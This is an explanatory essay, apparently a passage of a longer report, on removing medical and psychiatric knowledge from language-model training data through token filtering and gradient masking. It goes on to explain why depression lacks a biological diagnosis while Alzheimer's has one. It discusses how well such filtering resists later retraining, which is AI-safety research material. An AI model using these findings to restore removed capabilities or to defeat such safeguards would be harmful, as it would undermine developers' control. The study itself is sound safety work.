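Training a token classifier requires labeling millions of tokens as medical or not. Rathi and Radford automated the labeling with a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which depend on the token and its context and are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features drawn from a large stock. Researchers can often work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it.

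They used an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters.

1. One AI model wrote a short description of each feature, and a stronger one judged from the description whether the feature was medical. After Rathi and Radford had discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.

2. A token counted as medical if at least two of those features were unusually active, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average. One feature was not enough, because some respond to health in general and would also pick up ordinary biochemistry.

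3. The label then spread. A token next to a medical one became medical too if it activated any of the 600 features at all, and this step repeated until nothing changed. In the phrase "insert the catheter", the last word can pass its label to the first two.

An AI model therefore applied the definition of medicine at the first step, using brief descriptions such as "references to health and medical information". It could have classed a feature that responds to antidepressants as medical or not, and that one judgement would have affected the label on every mention of antidepressants.

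An invented sentence shows what this kind of labelling might do to a patient's story: "After the neurologist raised her dose of levetiracetam, she became certain that her sister was reading her letters." Levetiracetam is an epilepsy drug that occasionally causes delusions. A filter that followed the list would remove the drug and probably the neurologist, but keep the words about her sister reading her letters. The filtered text would no longer give the cause of the false belief, but a model could still learn from it what a person with such a belief is like.

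Reversing the filter is harder than swapping the columns, because the second half of that sentence contains no psychiatric vocabulary. Medical facts usually come with technical words, but people describe beliefs and suspicions in ordinary ones. A classifier that uses context might learn to recognise such passages, but success with "levetiracetam" is weak evidence that it would.

### From labels to a working classifier

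Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire training corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a filter that needs less. They labelled 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic texts and the rest web pages, and trained the filter on 8.2 million tokens from these documents. Half of those tokens were medical.

The word "virus" can be a medical term in one article and a computer security term in another, and the words that show which is meant may come after it. The filter therefore uses a pair of small language models, one trained to process text forwards and the other backwards, with a simple linear classifier fitted to their combined output. The final version reached an F1 score of 0.894 on a test set of web pages, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a larger off-the-shelf model.

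The National Library of Medicine's indexing algorithm scores lower, but it chooses among thousands of headings, while this classifier makes a single yes-or-no decision. The 0.894 score measures agreement with the sparse autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes. If those labels had misclassified every mention of delirium, a classifier that copied the error would have scored higher than one that classified delirium correctly.

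A second classifier, which judged whole documents, scored higher, at 0.941 against labels from an AI model, but made a worse filter. Only about 23 percent of the web documents had no medical tokens, and in 37 percent more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The remaining 40 percent or so contained a small amount of medicine, as in a history of a siege that mentions typhus. The document classifier picked out 18 percent of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so removing them discarded as much other text as medicine.

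Biomedical papers probably mix psychology with other subjects at least as thoroughly, because cancer and heart failure trials often include a mood questionnaire. A token filter could in principle keep the tumour measurements and drop the questionnaire.

A developer might not need a sparse autoencoder to build such a filter. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on cruder labels, which an AI model had given to whole sentences or documents, and the resulting filters were only a little worse. Existing labels such as PubMed's subject headings might therefore be an adequate starting point for psychiatry. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a large token classifier trained on a small one's flawed labels also outperformed the small one, but the same was not true of document classifiers.

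### Masking and removal

A language model learns by predicting each token from those before it and adjusting its parameters when it is wrong. Once the classifier has marked the medical tokens, there are two ways to keep a model from learning them. Masking leaves the marked tokens in the text, but errors in predicting them don't change the model's parameters. Removal does the same but also replaces each marked token with a blank placeholder, so the model never receives the word.

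Suppose the first four words of "Levodopa eased his tremor, and he began to paint again" are marked. Under masking, the model isn't trained to produce the word "levodopa", but it is trained to predict "he began to paint again" with the drug's name in view. It can therefore still learn to associate levodopa with people returning to activities like painting. Under removal, the model sees only blanks in place of the marked words. This makes the text less coherent, which may make it harder to learn from the words that remain.

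This difference would probably matter more for psychology than for medicine. If a filter masked the word "paranoid" in a case report but not the patient's actions, the model would be trained to predict what a paranoid patient does next.

### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted them into compute, the amount of calculation used in training. For example, if a filtered model trained with compute C reaches the same loss on medical papers as an unfiltered model trained with C/100, the filter has caused a 100-fold slowdown.

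For the largest models, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for filtering documents. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a 7,000-fold slowdown makes predictions far less than 7,000 times worse. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented exponent), a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise loss by about 56 percent and a 30-fold slowdown by about 19 percent. That is still a large difference, and deleting more text does not fully explain it. In a separate comparison, Rathi and Radford varied how much each filter removed, from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology.

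The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US licensing exam. On other subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, an AI judge rated the token-filtered models' answers correct ten to twenty times less often than the unfiltered model's.

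Rathi and Radford tested what the models had kept with a general-knowledge exam that includes sections on psychology, but they pooled the results for all non-scientific subjects. Separate psychology scores would have been an easy, if partial, check on whether the filter spared the material the list exempted.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether training the finished model on medical papers could restore its medical knowledge. For the largest models, undoing token removal took about 13 times as long as undoing a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Undoing document filtering took only one and a half times as long. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025, had already shown that document filtering resists this kind of retraining in a model of 6.9 billion parameters, nearly four times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest.

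EleutherAI's researchers also found that filtering does little once the missing information is in the prompt. A medical assistant's prompt would often contain that information, because a doctor asking about a difficult patient will describe what the patient says and does.

### The answer about botulism

Rathi and Radford print each model's answers to five randomly chosen health questions. One question was how adults usually get botulism, a paralysing illness that people mostly catch from contaminated food. The unfiltered model answered correctly. The model trained with masking wrote, "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute to the development of botulism", and also mentioned low self-esteem.

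The token-filtered models seem to answer with whatever the words in a question suggest, and "botulism" looks a bit like "bullying" and "bulimia". Their answers don't consistently explain diseases psychologically, as one might expect from models that have lost medicine but kept psychology. When asked whether damage to the retina from diabetes can be corrected, the model trained with removal did recommend approaching therapy with empathy. But the same model described botulism as a problem of cell division, and both token-filtered models explained the difference between a cold and Covid in terms of temperature.

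One or two sample answers can't establish the cause. Someone could test the idea by asking filtered and unfiltered models several hundred questions about bodily illnesses and counting the psychological explanations. If these were common only after filtering, that would suggest a risk of the reverse error with the opposite filter. A model trained without psychiatry might, for example, attribute despair to a vitamin deficiency.

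### What a filter for psychology would be up against

Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds tokens about medicine, which aren't necessarily the tokens that make a model good at medicine. The assumption that they are the same held up well in their experiments, but it looks less safe for a model's ability to predict people. A reader can learn to predict people from a novel or an argument on an internet forum, neither of which is about psychology. A biomedical corpus has few novels, but its many stories about patients may teach the same thing.

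When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They suggest compensating by giving up precision for very high recall, and relying on a large model to learn the useful subject from whatever is left. That works best where useful text is plentiful, as it is for biology on the web. But there may be only a handful of trials of a particular psychiatric drug, and a filter that removed most of them would leave a model of any size with little to learn from.

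Filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40 percent of the way through the training run than when it began at the start.

A medical system that knows little psychiatry would still have to recognise a psychiatric emergency and refer the person to someone else. A further experiment by Rathi and Radford is more encouraging on this point. They trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal declined about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, but not noticeably more of the other questions. They think the model had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easy when a whole subject is missing.

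But the token-filtered models were worse at distinctions within the missing subject, such as telling papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. By analogy, a system trained without psychiatry texts might identify a message as being about someone's state of mind but be poor at telling a suicidal patient from a student with exam nerves.

### Weak and strict filters on Wikipedia

Filtering a subject out of training data also makes models worse at closely related fields, even when those fields are left in. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. A strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment,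 because articles in those fields contain a lot of biology. A third method removed nothing and confined biology knowledge to a small set of parameters that the researchers could switch off later.

The compute penalty measures the harm from filtering. A penalty of 67 percent means an unfiltered model could have done equally well with 67 percent less compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
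|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Removable parameters | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The weak filter kept every article on medicine, but the model still became slightly worse at the adjacent fields, presumably because biology helps in understanding them. The strict filter removed hardly any more biology but did far more damage. Both filters improved general knowledge, because the models were trained with the same amount of compute on a smaller range of subjects.

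If the pattern carries over, a developer who removes psychiatry and worries that some of it survives in neurology would lose a lot of neurology knowledge by deleting that too, and would remove little more psychiatry. The weak filter's 7 percent is harder to apply here. Neurology may depend on psychiatry less than medicine depends on biology, or more in the case of dementia, and an experiment with Wikipedia can't show which. The figures also come from small models and measure only how well they predict text, not whether they can answer questions.

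### Where Wikipedia's topics put psychology

Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's classification service, which sorts articles into 64 topics. The full list is on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's engineers discuss their software. The topics include video games, fashion, and comics and anime, but neither psychology nor psychiatry. The nearest topics are biology, medicine and health, society, and philosophy and religion.

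The topics are based on tags that groups of volunteer Wikipedia editors, called WikiProjects, add to the articles they look after. *Wikipedia Articles and Associated WikiProject Templates* (Johnson and Halfaker, 2020) provides a scheme that assigns each project to a topic. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Clean up History and Society.Society in the topic taxonomy* reviews the projects under society, which include sociology, anthropology, disability and sexology but not psychology. This makes it less likely that psychology was assigned to society, but doesn't establish which topic it was assigned to.

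So the strict filter may have removed the article on schizophrenia as medicine and kept the one on persuasion, or it may have treated both alike. Shilov and colleagues also gave each article only its highest-scoring topic. Wikimedia's engineers had doubted that this would work well for their own purposes, because the classifier recognises geography so well that a geographic topic would often score highest. An article about an asylum in Vienna could easily have been classified under Europe.

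None of this was a problem for an experiment on biology, but a developer could not use the same labels to remove psychology, because none of them covers it.

### Parameters that can be switched off

The third method, which Shilov and colleagues call Selective GradienT Masking, is the best-developed version of the safeguard mentioned under the rule of no removal. They reserve a small part of every model layer for the unwanted subject, in this case 64 of 4,096 hidden units and one of 32 attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another).

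During training, articles labeled as biology update only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved parameters are turned off so that the model learns to work without them. All remaining text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology.

The method is attractive because it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled biology text tends to change them more than it changes the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they switched off the reserved parameters, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary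 model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than one percent of the unlabelled Spanish text. Larger models retained less, although the largest in this test had just 64 million parameters.

A neurologist and a psychiatrist describing the same confused patient use mostly the same words, whereas English and Spanish share few. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to the medical problem. In that experiment, the method removed more biology than either filter, and its damage to adjacent fields was between theirs.

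A developer could also get two systems from one training run, a complete version for psychiatric hospitals and a reduced one for chemists. But in the standard form of this method, the model was poor at biology even before anyone switched the parameters off, with a penalty of 85 percent. A looser form lowered that to 30 percent, but the penalty after switching off was then only 88 percent, which is weaker than either filter. For anyone who shares Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns, the complete version is also a risk, because it exists until someone disables part of it, and anyone who copies it gets the human model too.

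### The experiment with and without psychiatry

The work of Rathi and Radford and of Shilov and colleagues makes it plausible that a filter could remove most of what psychiatric texts teach a model about psychiatry. But neither team trained one biomedical model with psychiatry and another without it, so their work doesn't show how much worse the filtered model would be at neurology and drug research, or whether it would be any worse at predicting people.

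A direct experiment would need at least three models trained from scratch, because a general-purpose model would already have been trained on millions of conversations and stories. One would be trained on the full corpus, one on the corpus without psychiatry, and one on the corpus without an equal amount of text from an unrelated specialty such as dermatology. The third model is a control, since a model trained on less text may do worse whichever subject is removed.

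All three models would then answer questions on neurology, predict drug trial results, and read short stories in which one character is mistaken about what another has done. Psychiatry exam questions would be a poor substitute for the stories, because a model can get wrong how many weeks of low mood a diagnosis requires and still predict that a jealous man will check his wife's phone. If the model without psychiatry did no worse on the stories than the one without dermatology, removing psychiatry would have taken away useful knowledge without making the model safer.

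Model size could be an obstacle, since Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models were too weak to test even on medical exams. But HC4 has enough text to train a larger one. Shilov and colleagues follow a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, by which HC4's 89 billion tokens would suit a model of around 4.5 billion parameters, more than twice the size of Rathi and Radford's largest.

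## Depression: a diagnosis made from reported feelings

About 15 percent of people have major depression at some point in their lives, so a medical system trained without data on it would miss one of the most common illnesses. A developer who wanted to include depression but exclude data about the mind might hope to describe it through the body, using sleep, weight or a blood test. Psychiatrists have also spent decades looking for a physical description, and have searched the DNA of millions of people.

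### Nine symptoms

Many doctors and most researchers diagnose depression with the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints the nine symptoms from the current edition. The right-hand column of this table shows what someone could record about each symptom without inferring a mental state.

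| Symptom | What someone could record |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Nothing |
| Much less interest or pleasure in activities | Nothing |
| Marked change in weight or appetite | Weight |
| Sleeping too little or too much | Hours of sleep |
| Agitated or slowed movement | The movement, which other people must be able to see |
| Fatigue or loss of energy | Arguably, how active the patient is |
| Feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt | Nothing |
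| Trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding | Nothing |
| Recurrent thoughts of death or suicide, or a suicide attempt | An injury, but not the intention behind it |

A patient must have at least five of the nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and these must be a change from how the patient was before. At least one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with work, relationships or other important parts of life.

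A diagnosis of depression based only on bodily signs could include changes in weight, sleep and movement, and perhaps fatigue if a wrist monitor is an acceptable measure of energy. That is at most four symptoms, but the diagnosis requires five, and at least one must be depressed mood or loss of interest. Lowering the threshold to four would not help much, because cancer can cause weight loss, broken sleep, slow movement and exhaustion in someone who is not depressed.

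A developer could also try to avoid relying on reported feelings by describing low mood, loss of interest and poor concentration as behaviour, since the criteria let a doctor rely on what other people observe for these symptoms. The developer might record, for example, that a man cries most days, has stopped seeing his friends and cannot finish a newspaper article. But people also cry after a funeral and avoid their friends after a quarrel. An observer who takes the tears as a sign of depression has already inferred what the man feels, and a model that made such inferences well would have a fairly good human model.

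The bodily symptoms also seem to be weaker signs of the illness. *The structure of the symptoms of major depression*, an analysis of people's worst episodes in a large population sample, reports that problems with sleep, appetite and weight were associated mainly with age and body mass. They were only weakly linked to the known risk factors for depression, whereas symptoms such as worthlessness and hopelessness were strongly linked to them. However, in *Predictive potential of somatic symptoms for the identification of subthreshold depression*, a group of complaints about energy distinguished depressed from healthy people in primary care better than other bodily symptoms did. But that group included feeling unwell most of the time and feeling less healthy than one's friends, which a patient still has to report.

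About two thirds of depressed patients in primary care give only physical symptoms as their reason for coming, according to *Factor analysis of the Zung self-rating depression scale in a large sample*. A filter that searched clinical notes for words about mood would therefore miss many consultations with depressed people.

### From feelings to a number

The PHQ-9 is a rating scale that patients fill in themselves, with one question for each of the nine symptoms. Patients answer each question from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27, and doctors commonly treat 10 or more as a sign of probable depression. The usual version of the Hamilton scale has 17 items, which a clinician rates by interviewing the patient. The Montgomery-Åsberg scale (MADRS) has ten items, which a clinician rates from 0 to 6.

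A total score alone reveals very little about a person's mind. Suppose a woman with cancer scores 3 on each of the PHQ-9's questions about sleep, tiredness, appetite and movement, and 0 on the rest, for a total of 12. A man who scores 3 on each of the questions about low mood, loss of interest, worthlessness and thoughts of death, and 0 on the rest, also totals 12. A model that learned only the totals could not tell these two people apart, let alone predict what either would do next. The Hamilton scale has a similar weakness. Three of its items concern insomnia, so a drug that only helps people sleep can lower the total by up to six points.

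Trial reports usually average these totals over hundreds of people. For example, a report might state that the mean Hamilton score fell by 11 points on a drug and by 9 on a placebo. Such an average would be almost useless for manipulating anyone.

Scores for individual questions give somewhat more information, such as how often people who feel worthless also think about death. These patterns amount to a crude statistical model of people, which leaves out why a particular person feels worthless and whom they have told.

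Scores are more informative when a corpus pairs them with the patient's own words. *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* is about training a system to estimate a person's individual symptoms from text, a task in which the scores serve as the correct answers. A system that does this well has learned to infer feelings from the way someone talks. In principle, the rule that filters by kind of text would separate these pairs by removing the patients' accounts.

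### 697 genetic associations

If researchers could identify depression from genes, scans or blood, a developer could replace the diagnostic criteria and rating scales with a laboratory result. Genes are a reasonable place to look because twin and family studies suggest that inheritance accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in risk.

A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people with and without an illness at millions of positions to find variants that are more common in one group. The largest such study of depression is the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium's *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), with 688,808 cases and 4,364,225 controls from 29 countries. The 697 associations lie in 635 regions of the genome, 293 of which were newly linked to depression.

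The consortium's results point to genes that affect the receiving side of connections between nerve cells, and to particular nerve cells in the amygdala and hippocampus. The proteins that existing antidepressants act on turned up more often than expected by chance. The analysis also suggested other drugs that might be worth trying, including pregabalin, which doctors use for pain and anxiety, and modafinil, which they use for sleepiness caused by narcolepsy.

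These findings cannot serve as a diagnostic test. The common variants in the study account for 8.4 percent of the variation in risk, far below the estimate from twins. When the researchers combined variants into a single score for each person of European ancestry, it explained 5.8 percent. A randomly chosen person with depression would have a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person about 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the largest group of African ancestry, the score did not predict depression.

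To find the variants, the consortium needed to know who was depressed. For participants of European ancestry, it weighted each source of this information by how much it contributed to the statistics. Health records accounted for 54 percent, people's own reports that they had received the diagnosis for 27 percent, symptom questionnaires for 14 percent and clinical interviews for 4 percent. In nearly every case, the person had at some point described their feelings to an interviewer or a doctor, or on a form.

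### Different questions, different genes

Some geneticists think such brief methods find the wrong genes. *Minimal phenotyping yields genome-wide association signals of low specificity for major depression* (Cai, Revez and colleagues, 2020) compared several definitions of depression within the UK Biobank, a study of half a million British adults. The loosest counted anyone who had seen a doctor for nerves, anxiety, tension or depression. The strictest used an online questionnaire covering the DSM criteria, including how long symptoms lasted and how much they interfered with life.

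Common variants explained 11 to 14 percent of the variation in risk under the loose definitions, which relied on seeking help or reporting a diagnosis, and 26 percent under the strict one. The figure rose to 32 percent for people with more than one episode. Simulations by Cai and colleagues suggested that the loose definitions counted some healthy people, and some people with other conditions, as depressed. Adding only milder cases of the same illness should have left heritability about the same.

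They also examined 27 genetic regions found using the help-seeking definitions. Ten had a detectable effect on strictly defined depression, but all ten also affected smoking, schizophrenia and neuroticism (a tendency towards frequent worry and low mood). The ten also had an effect in people who had sought help but had never had two weeks of low mood or lost interest.

In *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder*, Flint (2023) argues that most of the large genetic studies of depression have mapped a general tendency to feel bad, which he calls dysphoria. He infers from research on screening questions that more than half of the people who screen positive for depression on a single question do not have the disorder. He expects that drugs designed around these genes would also alter patients' neuroticism.

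In its 2025 paper, the consortium defends mixing the methods. Genetic correlations between its four kinds of case ranged from 0.78 to 0.88, where 1 would mean identical inherited influences, and the definitions conflicted at only one of 570 regions. Flint had already objected to this kind of argument. In an earlier study, the correlation between groups of depressed people averaged 0.76, but depression also correlated at 0.70 with neuroticism and 0.67 with tiredness, and nobody would accept tiredness as a diagnosis of depression. He squares the correlation to estimate how much two groups share. By that measure, the consortium's definitions still differ in 23 to 39 percent of their genetic influences.

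The link to antidepressant targets is good evidence that even rough definitions find biology relevant to treatment, but careful diagnosis can make up for a smaller sample. *Multiple measures of depression to enhance validity of major depressive disorder* recounts that the first study to find and replicate genetic associations recruited about 5,300 Chinese women whom health professionals had diagnosed with repeated episodes. The largest study at the time had 9,240 cases and found no associations. Dahl, Thompson and colleagues, including Cai and Flint, tried to get the benefits of both approaches by combining several measures of depression in *Phenotype integration improves power and preserves specificity in biobank-based genetic studies* (2023).

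Cai and colleagues found a stronger inherited signal when people had answered more detailed questions about their feelings, which is an awkward result for a developer. A model also needs to know what those questions were. Otherwise, it couldn't tell that a "case" in one genetics paper met the full criteria, while a "case" in another was someone who had once seen a doctor about nerves.

### Brain scans and laboratory tests

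Early brain-scan studies were mostly small, and some reported that a computer could identify depressed people with up to 91 percent accuracy. In *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025) tried the same task with 7,012 people from 31 sites around the world. They trained two kinds of model on the thickness of the brain's outer layer and the shape of its folds. On data from sites not used in training, one had a balanced accuracy of 51 percent and the other 53 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for patients and for healthy people, so random guessing would average 50 percent.

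Accuracy rose slightly, to 58 and 55 percent, when the training and test data both included people from every site. Hospitals use different scanners and recruit different patients. If one hospital contributes mostly patients and another mostly healthy volunteers, a model can do well by recognising which hospital a scan came from. This may explain some of the earlier successes.

Goya-Maldonado and colleagues used only scans of brain structure, and diagnoses may have varied between hospitals. Winter, Blanke and colleagues largely address these limitations in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*. They studied 1,801 people at two German sites that used the same scanning protocol, and trained interviewers diagnosed everyone in the same structured way. The data included scans of brain structure, brain activity and the physical connections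 between regions, as well as a genetic score. They trained 2.4 million models and got accuracies between 48.1 and 62.0 percent. Combining the types of scan did not improve accuracy, nor did restricting the analysis to people who were currently depressed.

Unreliable diagnoses could also explain the poor results, because a scan cannot match a label that is often wrong. To test this, Winter and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research, that the diagnosis had a reliability of only 0.28, where 1 means that clinicians always agree. They then estimated how well the models would have done with perfectly reliable data and found no substantial improvement.

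Blood and urine tests have done a little better. In *Feasibility of diagnosing major depressive disorder*, Jentsch, Burger and colleagues (2026) measured 34 substances in 160 patients and 120 healthy people. In the combined data, their test ranked a depressed person above a healthy one 81 percent of the time. When they developed the test on two groups of patients and tried it on a third, this fell to between 62 and 72 percent. Even those figures may be too high, because the same healthy people were used for comparison in both development and testing.

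All these researchers used diagnoses based on reported symptoms as the correct answers. Without those diagnoses, a corpus would contain nothing to relate the scans and blood results to. A biomarker judged by how well it matches the diagnoses also could not show that the interviews were wrong. Researchers would need another outcome to show that, such as who recovers on a particular drug.

### The search for biological subtypes

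Many researchers instead conclude from these failures that depression is several illnesses under one name, and that a search for a single biological sign is therefore bound to fail. The criteria make this plausible, since 227 combinations of symptoms satisfy the rule of five, and two patients can qualify while sharing only one symptom. The threshold of five has little science behind it. Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) reports that Robert Spitzer, who oversaw an earlier edition of the manual, said that four symptoms had seemed too few and six too many.

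*Transdiagnostic Biomarkers of Psychopathology* similarly argues that, across research as a whole, useful biomarkers remain scarce partly because researchers keep organising their studies around diagnoses that mix different conditions and overlap with one another. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, calls for drug trials to select patients by biology, as trials in Alzheimer's disease now do. It also calls for large shared datasets and common measurement standards.

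An average across all depressed patients could hide a subtype. Suppose a quarter of them have a distinctive brain pattern, which a test detects 90 percent of the time, and the other three quarters have brains like those of healthy people. If the test wrongly flags 10 percent of people without the pattern, it will identify 30 percent of all depressed patients and clear 90 percent of healthy people. Its balanced accuracy is then 60 percent, close to the best that Winter and colleagues achieved, even though it detects 90 percent of the patients with the pattern. On the same assumptions, the 53 percent in the study of brain structure means the distinctive group could make up only about 7 or 8 percent of patients.

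The best evidence for subtypes comes from treatment. Psychiatric Times describes two possible subtypes proposed by a committee planning the next DSM. About 27 percent of depressed patients have raised C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation measured in routine blood tests. These patients appear to do better on certain other antidepressants than on SSRIs, the drugs doctors usually try first. A second group, about 25 percent, has reduced activity in brain regions that control attention and thinking. These patients respond poorly to SSRIs but benefit from cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain.

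If these findings hold up, doctors could choose a treatment by using a test instead of by trial and error. But Khalsa and colleagues, who support the search, list C-reactive protein among the markers that looked promising in early studies and did not replicate in larger trials. The committee also accepts that no biomarker is yet good enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, except in Alzheimer's disease. *Prognostic Biomarkers and Precision Psychiatry*, a review of the evidence, concludes that the present value of biomarkers is in predicting how an illness will develop and in grouping patients, not in diagnosis.

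The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) sets biologically grounded diagnoses as an eventual goal. Even with such diagnoses, researchers would have to ask patients how they felt to find out whether a treatment chosen on the basis of a test had worked.

### Where the four rules put depression

The rule by subject removes all material on depression, including the consortium's genetics research and antidepressant trials. This would also affect care outside psychiatry. Jentsch and colleagues cite an analysis in which general practitioners recognised only about half of their depressed patients, and a system trained under this rule could not help them find the rest.

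The rule by cause also removes depression, since it has no accepted biomarker and 697 small statistical associations do not amount to a known cause. Doctors may diagnose major depression only after ruling out a drug or another illness as the direct cause, and SAMHSA's *DSM-5 Changes* (2016) gives an underactive thyroid as an example. Low mood from a thyroid disorder has a bodily cause, so the rule keeps it. A model would learn about despair in patients with abnormal thyroid tests but not about the same despair in patients with normal ones, which might lead it to look for a thyroid problem in everyone.

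If doctors came to accept inflammation as the mark of one kind of depression, it would be hard to tell which patients in past trials had that kind, because most of those trials didn't measure C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation.

No removal keeps all the literature on depression, including the therapy manuals and the patients' stories.

The rule by kind of text fits depression best. It keeps the criteria, scores, genetics and scans, which are nearly everything a drug researcher would need, but it removes case narratives. After a death or financial ruin, people may sleep badly, eat little and feel intensely sad without being ill, though some also have depression. Under DSM-5-TR, doctors must decide such cases by clinical judgement, based on the person's history and how people in their culture express distress. Case narratives are the texts most likely to teach that judgement.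 A model trained without them could count a widow's symptoms and report how the average patient responds to a drug, but a psychiatrist should decide whether she has depression as well as grief.

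## Dementia: a biological definition and its limits

Alzheimer's is among the diseases best suited to training a medical AI on physiology alone. It is the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory or thinking severe enough to interfere with daily life. Since 2024, one influential set of criteria has defined it entirely by proteins in the brain, and doctors can now look for those proteins with a blood test, whereas depression has no comparable definition or test.

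Dementia has other causes, however. One is behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, in which an early sign is often that a person stops caring how other people feel.

### A diagnosis without symptoms

Two proteins are characteristic of Alzheimer's disease. Beta-amyloid is a protein fragment that clumps into plaques between nerve cells. Tau normally helps support the inner structure of nerve cells, but in Alzheimer's it collects extra phosphate groups and forms tangles inside the cells. Amyloid usually builds up first, often more than ten years before anyone notices a problem. Tau then spreads through the outer layer of the brain, and symptoms correlate much more closely with tau than with amyloid.

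A workgroup of the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, defined the disease by these changes. Under *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), one abnormal result on an approved early test is enough for a diagnosis. The test can be a PET scan, which uses a radioactive tracer that sticks to plaques, or an analysis of spinal fluid or blood. A person without symptoms can therefore have Alzheimer's disease.

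Symptoms are not enough to diagnose Alzheimer's either, because other diseases cause the same ones. Jack and colleagues describe an 89-year-old man with failing memory whom doctors had treated for Alzheimer's for several years. Scans showed amyloid but too little tau to explain how much his brain had shrunk, so he probably had a second disease.

Jack and colleagues used autopsy records to check that a scan for amyloid also gives information about tau. Of 4,637 people who had symptoms and a moderate or large number of plaques, 95 percent also had widespread tangles. Among people who had died without symptoms, the figure was between 74 and 87 percent in two collections of brains.

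Researchers validate blood tests for Alzheimer's against scans or spinal fluid, and they validated the scans against brains at autopsy. Unlike the evidence behind every proposed test for depression, this evidence doesn't require asking patients how they feel. A developer could include all of it in a training corpus without adding anything about human thought.

Under the criteria, doctors do consider mental symptoms when they assess how far the disease has advanced. Each patient has a biological stage, based on scans, and a clinical stage from 0 to 6, based on memory, thinking and daily life. A recent change in mood, anxiety or motivation alone can place a person at stage 2 if life events do not explain it. If a widower with amyloid in his brain has lost interest in his garden, the doctor has to decide whether he is grieving, as a psychiatrist does when diagnosing depression.

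### Blood tests since 2025

In May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first blood test for use in diagnosing Alzheimer's. The test, Lumipulse, compares levels of beta-amyloid and p-tau217, a form of tau with a phosphate group at a particular position. By August 2026, the Alzheimer's Association (2026) counted four cleared tests, one of which can only rule the disease out. Psychiatric News' *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer's in Adults* (2026) gives results for the two newest, which appear here with those for Lumipulse.

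| Test | People in the study | Agreement with scans or spinal fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Lumipulse | 499 | Confirmed 91.7% of positive results and 97.3% of negative results |
| PrecivityAD2 | 1,142 | Correct for 98% of people with amyloid and 93% of people without |
| Elecsys pTau217 | 2,148 | Matched the scan in 88% of people with cognitive impairment and 91% of those without |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tests. Lumipulse also gave just under a fifth of patients an indeterminate result, and these results are not included in its figures.

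The FDA cleared the tests for people who already have symptoms, and it expects doctors to interpret the results alongside other information. Part of the reason is that a positive result is less reliable in groups where amyloid is less common. Suppose a test is right for 90 percent of people with amyloid and 90 percent of people without it. In a memory clinic where 600 of 1,000 patients have amyloid, it gives 540 correct positives and 40 false ones, so a positive result is right 93 percent of the time. Among 1,000 people without symptoms, of whom 150 have amyloid, it gives 135 correct positives and 85 false ones, so a positive result is right only 61 percent of the time.

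A doctor therefore needs to know about a patient's memory to interpret the blood test. In a corpus, that information could be just a memory test score, without any account of, for example, a man getting lost on the way home from his own shop.

### Ill, or at risk

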